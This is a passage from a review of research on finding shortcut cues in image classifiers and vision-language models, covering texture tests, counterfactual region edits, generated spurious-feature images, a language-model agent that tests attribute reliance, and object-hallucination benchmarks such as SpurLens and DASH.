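In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) searched for cues without relying on classifier errors or guesses about which cues mattered. They gave a ResNet-50 5,640 pictures of textures, sorted into 47 kinds such as "bubbly" and "scaly", and counted how often it assigned each kind to each ImageNet class. It labelled 24.7% of the polka-dotted pictures "bib". A ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, did so for 34.0%. The researchers looked through some of the training images and easily found several bibs with polka dots. They didn't count them or check how common dots are in other classes, so this supports, but doesn't establish, the explanation that the networks learned the association from the training images.

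The study's results for "meshed" pictures are also relevant to the fence pattern from the 2022 test. The ResNet-50 labelled 14.8% of these pictures "chainlink fence", 14.0% "honeycomb" and 13.7% "window screen", so mesh in general seems to be a fairly weak cue for the fence class. Some of the pictures may also show real fences, since the dataset contains textured objects as well as bare patterns.

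"Velvet" was among the ResNet-50's three most common predictions for 19 of the 47 textures, including "stained", "marbled" and "porous". It may be a default for pictures the network can't recognise, as "maze" and "carton" seemed to be for pictures with black squares. The link between dots and bibs is more specific, but a texture that fills the whole frame doesn't show how a few dots would affect the network's prediction for a picture of a dog.

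### Counting which parts of a picture matter

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, edit ordinary photographs one part at a time. A segmentation model divides each image into labelled regions, such as "river" or "person". Another program blurs, recolours or repaints one region, and the classifier labels the result. If $x_j$ is image $x$ with region $j$ edited and $C$ is the predicted class, the count for a label $l$ is

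$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_x \sum_j \mathbf{1}\left[\text{region } j \text{ has label } l \text{ and } C(x_j) \neq C(x)\right]$$

An ImageNet test used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 to replace the water around boats with grass. A ResNet-50's prediction changed for 68.8% of the edits that replaced a river and 71.5% of those that replaced the sea. After one edit, the model classified a rowing boat as a "tub".

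Hinns and Martens tested whether the tables can reveal a known shortcut by adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras and training a classifier on it. Removing the watermark changed the prediction for only 1.2% of all training images, compared with 5.3% for editing trees, because most pictures had no watermark. When they divided by how often each region occurred, the watermark ranked first, with the prediction changing in 24.5% of cases, compared with 16.3% for trees. But "banner" reached 23.8% and "rock" 21.7%, so someone who didn't know about the watermark would have had about as much reason to suspect those two, which nobody had planted.

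They also had to specify watermarks as a target for segmentation, because the standard model they used for other objects has only 133 labels, and none is for watermarks. That model also often labelled zebras as horses. Editing one region at a time can also miss cues the classifier uses, because the rest of the picture may be enough to keep the prediction the same.

### Generating pictures of a cue

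Neuhaus and colleagues had to search millions of photographs for empty feeders. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* replaces the search with an image generator. For each of six classes, the researchers picked six pictures from Spurious ImageNet that misled all four of their test classifiers, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. They added a term to the training objective that used the weighted features $\psi_k$ from the original search to steer the generator toward the cue. With the fine-tuned model, they generated 75 new pictures per class.

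The table gives the share of pictures, in percent, that each classifier labelled "hummingbird".

| Classifier | Spurious ImageNet | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original weights | 60.0 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 37.3 | 60.0 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.3 | 98.0 |

These four classifiers had also been used to choose the six examples, so the higher rates are partly a result of selection. A fifth classifier would have been a better test. The new training term also contributed little. The average rate over the six classes was 91.2% without it and between 83.6% and 93.8% with it, depending on its strength.

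The generated pictures looked less natural than real ones. Ten people rated a mixture of both, giving the top score in 46% of ratings for real pictures and 20% for generated ones. When the prompt moved the flower to a beach or a market and the new scene was clearly visible, the pictures no longer misled the classifiers consistently. Changing a red flower to another colour also changed the classifiers' answer, while a backpack in the style of the flower had no effect. These results fit the earlier observation that the "feeder" cue includes red flowers, and suggest that redness isn't enough by itself, though the researchers show only a few examples.

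### An agent that runs its own experiments

In all of these methods, people still design the test. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, left most of this to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images. Its input is a vision model and a concept, such as "teddy bear", and its output is a sentence describing what raises or lowers the vision model's score for that concept. The language model writes short programs that call other tools, and works as follows:

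1. It can retrieve the ImageNet pictures with the highest scores for the concept, and lists hypotheses about what they have in common.
2. It tests each hypothesis by generating pictures from a text description or editing existing ones, for example by changing the colour of a suit.
3. The vision model scores these pictures. The agent compares the scores, revises its list and runs more tests until it settles on one description.
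4. A separate copy of the language model reads the description and writes prompts for 20 new pictures. All of them should show the concept, but only ten should have the suspected attribute. An image generator produces the pictures and the vision model scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent receives the pictures and scores, looks for what it missed and begins another round.

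For one vision model, the agent first concluded that teddy bears scored higher in educational settings. In the check with 20 pictures, bears that a child was playing with scored highest, so the agent's next hypotheses were about the child instead of the classroom. The researchers allowed ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four. Each round took 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

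To measure how often the agent is right, Li and colleagues built 130 vision models with known biases, spanning 18 kinds. Each model combines two existing networks. One might detect birds and the other beaches. If the bird isn't on a beach, the combined model reduces its score by a fixed fraction. A 90% reduction would lower a score of 0.8 to 0.08, and a 50% reduction would lower it to 0.4.

The main measure was how accurately a description predicts the scores of 20 new generated pictures. A description that correctly predicts "high" or "low" for 17 of them gets 0.85. This accuracy rose over the rounds and ended above that of three simpler methods, including one that ran ten agents without step 5 and kept the best answer. But the agent uses almost the same measure to decide whether to continue, so some improvement is to be expected.

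In a more independent check, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer to the planted bias. For the strong biases, it chose the agent's description over that of each simpler method only 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The agent did worse when there were two biases. It named both in four of the five models that required both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, but in only one of the five where either was enough. For the bench model that required only one, it concluded that the model responded more strongly to traditional park benches in natural settings. Without the self-check, the agent never found both biases. These planted biases are also easier to describe than many real ones, because each began as a phrase such as "beach background". A cue that a network learns in training may be a mixture with no short name, such as feeders and red flowers.

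Li and colleagues then ran the agent on two ordinary models, CLIP and a version of the YOLOv8 object detector trained for autonomous driving. They checked the agent's findings on real photographs with and without each attribute. The table shows average similarity scores for CLIP and average detection scores for YOLOv8.

| Concept and model | Attribute the agent found | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
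|---|---|---|---|
| "Teacher", CLIP | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| "Scientist", CLIP | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| "Biker", YOLOv8 | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| "Pedestrian", YOLOv8 | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference always had the same direction on real photographs as on generated ones, but it was smaller for "teacher" and twice as large for "pedestrian". The real photographs with and without a crosswalk showed different scenes, so those without one may also have shown smaller or more distant people. It isn't clear that the classroom is a shortcut, since a teacher in the street looks like anyone else. Li and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether such a dependency is harmful.

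### Edited photographs compared with pasted patches

Pasting an object into a photo changes only the pixels it covers and is easy to repeat exactly, but the result looks unnatural. An image generator can give a hat a fitting shadow or turn a lake into a meadow. It doesn't need a three-dimensional model of each object, as the rendered scenes of 2021 did.

However, a generator may change more than the cue. When Hinns and Martens asked Stable Diffusion to replace water with grass, it also altered the faces of people in one boat and added text on top of the grass. They found these unwanted changes difficult to detect automatically, though the changes were minimal when the edited region was small and they gave no prompt. Copying back the original pixels outside the water would restore the faces but could leave a visible seam.

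Repainting the water as different water would also serve as a control, like the neutral patch, but Hinns and Martens don't report doing this. If it changed the prediction for 20% of the boats, the repainting itself could explain a good part of the 71.5%.

The generator's associations are harder to deal with. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when the prompt asked for "a person wearing a tie". If someone uses it to test whether a classifier expects ties in offices, the office pictures may also contain more suits, which could explain a higher score. Pasting in a tie avoids this problem because it doesn't add a suit.

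To see how much this matters, the researchers varied the proportion of men in the agent's prompts from 0% to 100% while it studied a tie detector with a planted preference for men. The agent found the preference every time, but needed more rounds when the generated images showed mostly men, presumably because it rarely saw a woman with a tie for comparison. In another test, the researchers replaced half of its prompts with empty ones, and it noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials. It was less successful at finding planted biases that run against stereotypes, such as a preference for aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the language model's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers.

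*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) combines CLIP's internal representation of an object with representations of many different scenes, instead of editing pixels. This avoids seams and altered faces, but it leaves no picture that a person could inspect to see whether the combination makes sense.

### Vision-language models

CLIP-type models still depend on context in recent tests. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 of them on sets of related images. Each set starts from one picture, such as a swan, and varies the background, viewpoint, size or position separately. This improves on an earlier benchmark, CounterAnimals, which sorted animal photographs into "easy" and "hard" groups by CLIP's accuracy and treated the hard ones as evidence of reliance on backgrounds. As the paper points out, CLIP can also make errors while responding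 mainly to the animal, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah.

Rewording the class names can improve CLIP's accuracy on the group it classifies worst. When Kim and colleagues added the settings they had found, such as "in the forest" and "on the ocean", accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds rose from 50.3% to 61.7%. Adding keywords unrelated to the bias lowered it to 45.4%. *SAGE* (2025) also works through the prompt, and reports a good balance between average and worst-group accuracy without prior knowledge of the bias.

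Models that answer questions about pictures avoid the limit of one label per picture, because one can ask about each object separately. *SpurLens* asks whether an object is in the picture and computes

$$\text{gap} = \Pr[\text{"yes"} \mid \text{cue}] - \Pr[\text{"yes"} \mid \text{no cue}]$$

once for photographs that contain the object and once for photographs that don't. An object detector ranks real photographs by how clearly they show each cue that GPT-4 proposed. Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but 83% of unusual settings such as warehouses. In street scenes without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often as in random pictures without a hydrant.

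Removing the strongest cues lowered recognition on COCO from 88.0% to 67.6% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. False reports of absent objects were 26 times as common with the cue as without it, though a 26-fold increase can still be small in absolute terms, such as a rise from 0.1% to 2.6%. The method keeps only the cue with the largest gap for each object, so these results are for the worst cues it found, not typical ones. In 93% of the COCO pictures that people checked, they agreed with the detector about whether a cue was present, so faulty detections are unlikely to explain the result.

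*DASH* (2025) looks for false reports on a larger scale. It uses generated pictures and text queries to search billions of web images for photographs in which a model reports an object that a separate detector doesn't find. It then retrieves similar photographs to check whether the error recurs, and groups these photographs. The method resembles the search for empty feeders, but a detector, rather than people, checks that the object is missing. If the detector misses a small dam, DASH counts the model's correct "yes" as an error.

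Better prompts didn't solve the problem in *SpurLens*. Asking the question in several ways or telling the model to reason first helped slightly in some cases, but naming the misleading cue made no meaningful difference. The tested models are fairly small or old. The newest, Qwen-3.5-9B, is from 2026 and has nine billion parameters, and the only closed one, GPT-4o-mini, is from 2024. All of them showed substantial biases, but *SpurLens* picks different cues for each model, so its results can't show whether newer models are less affected. They also don't cover the largest models of 2026.
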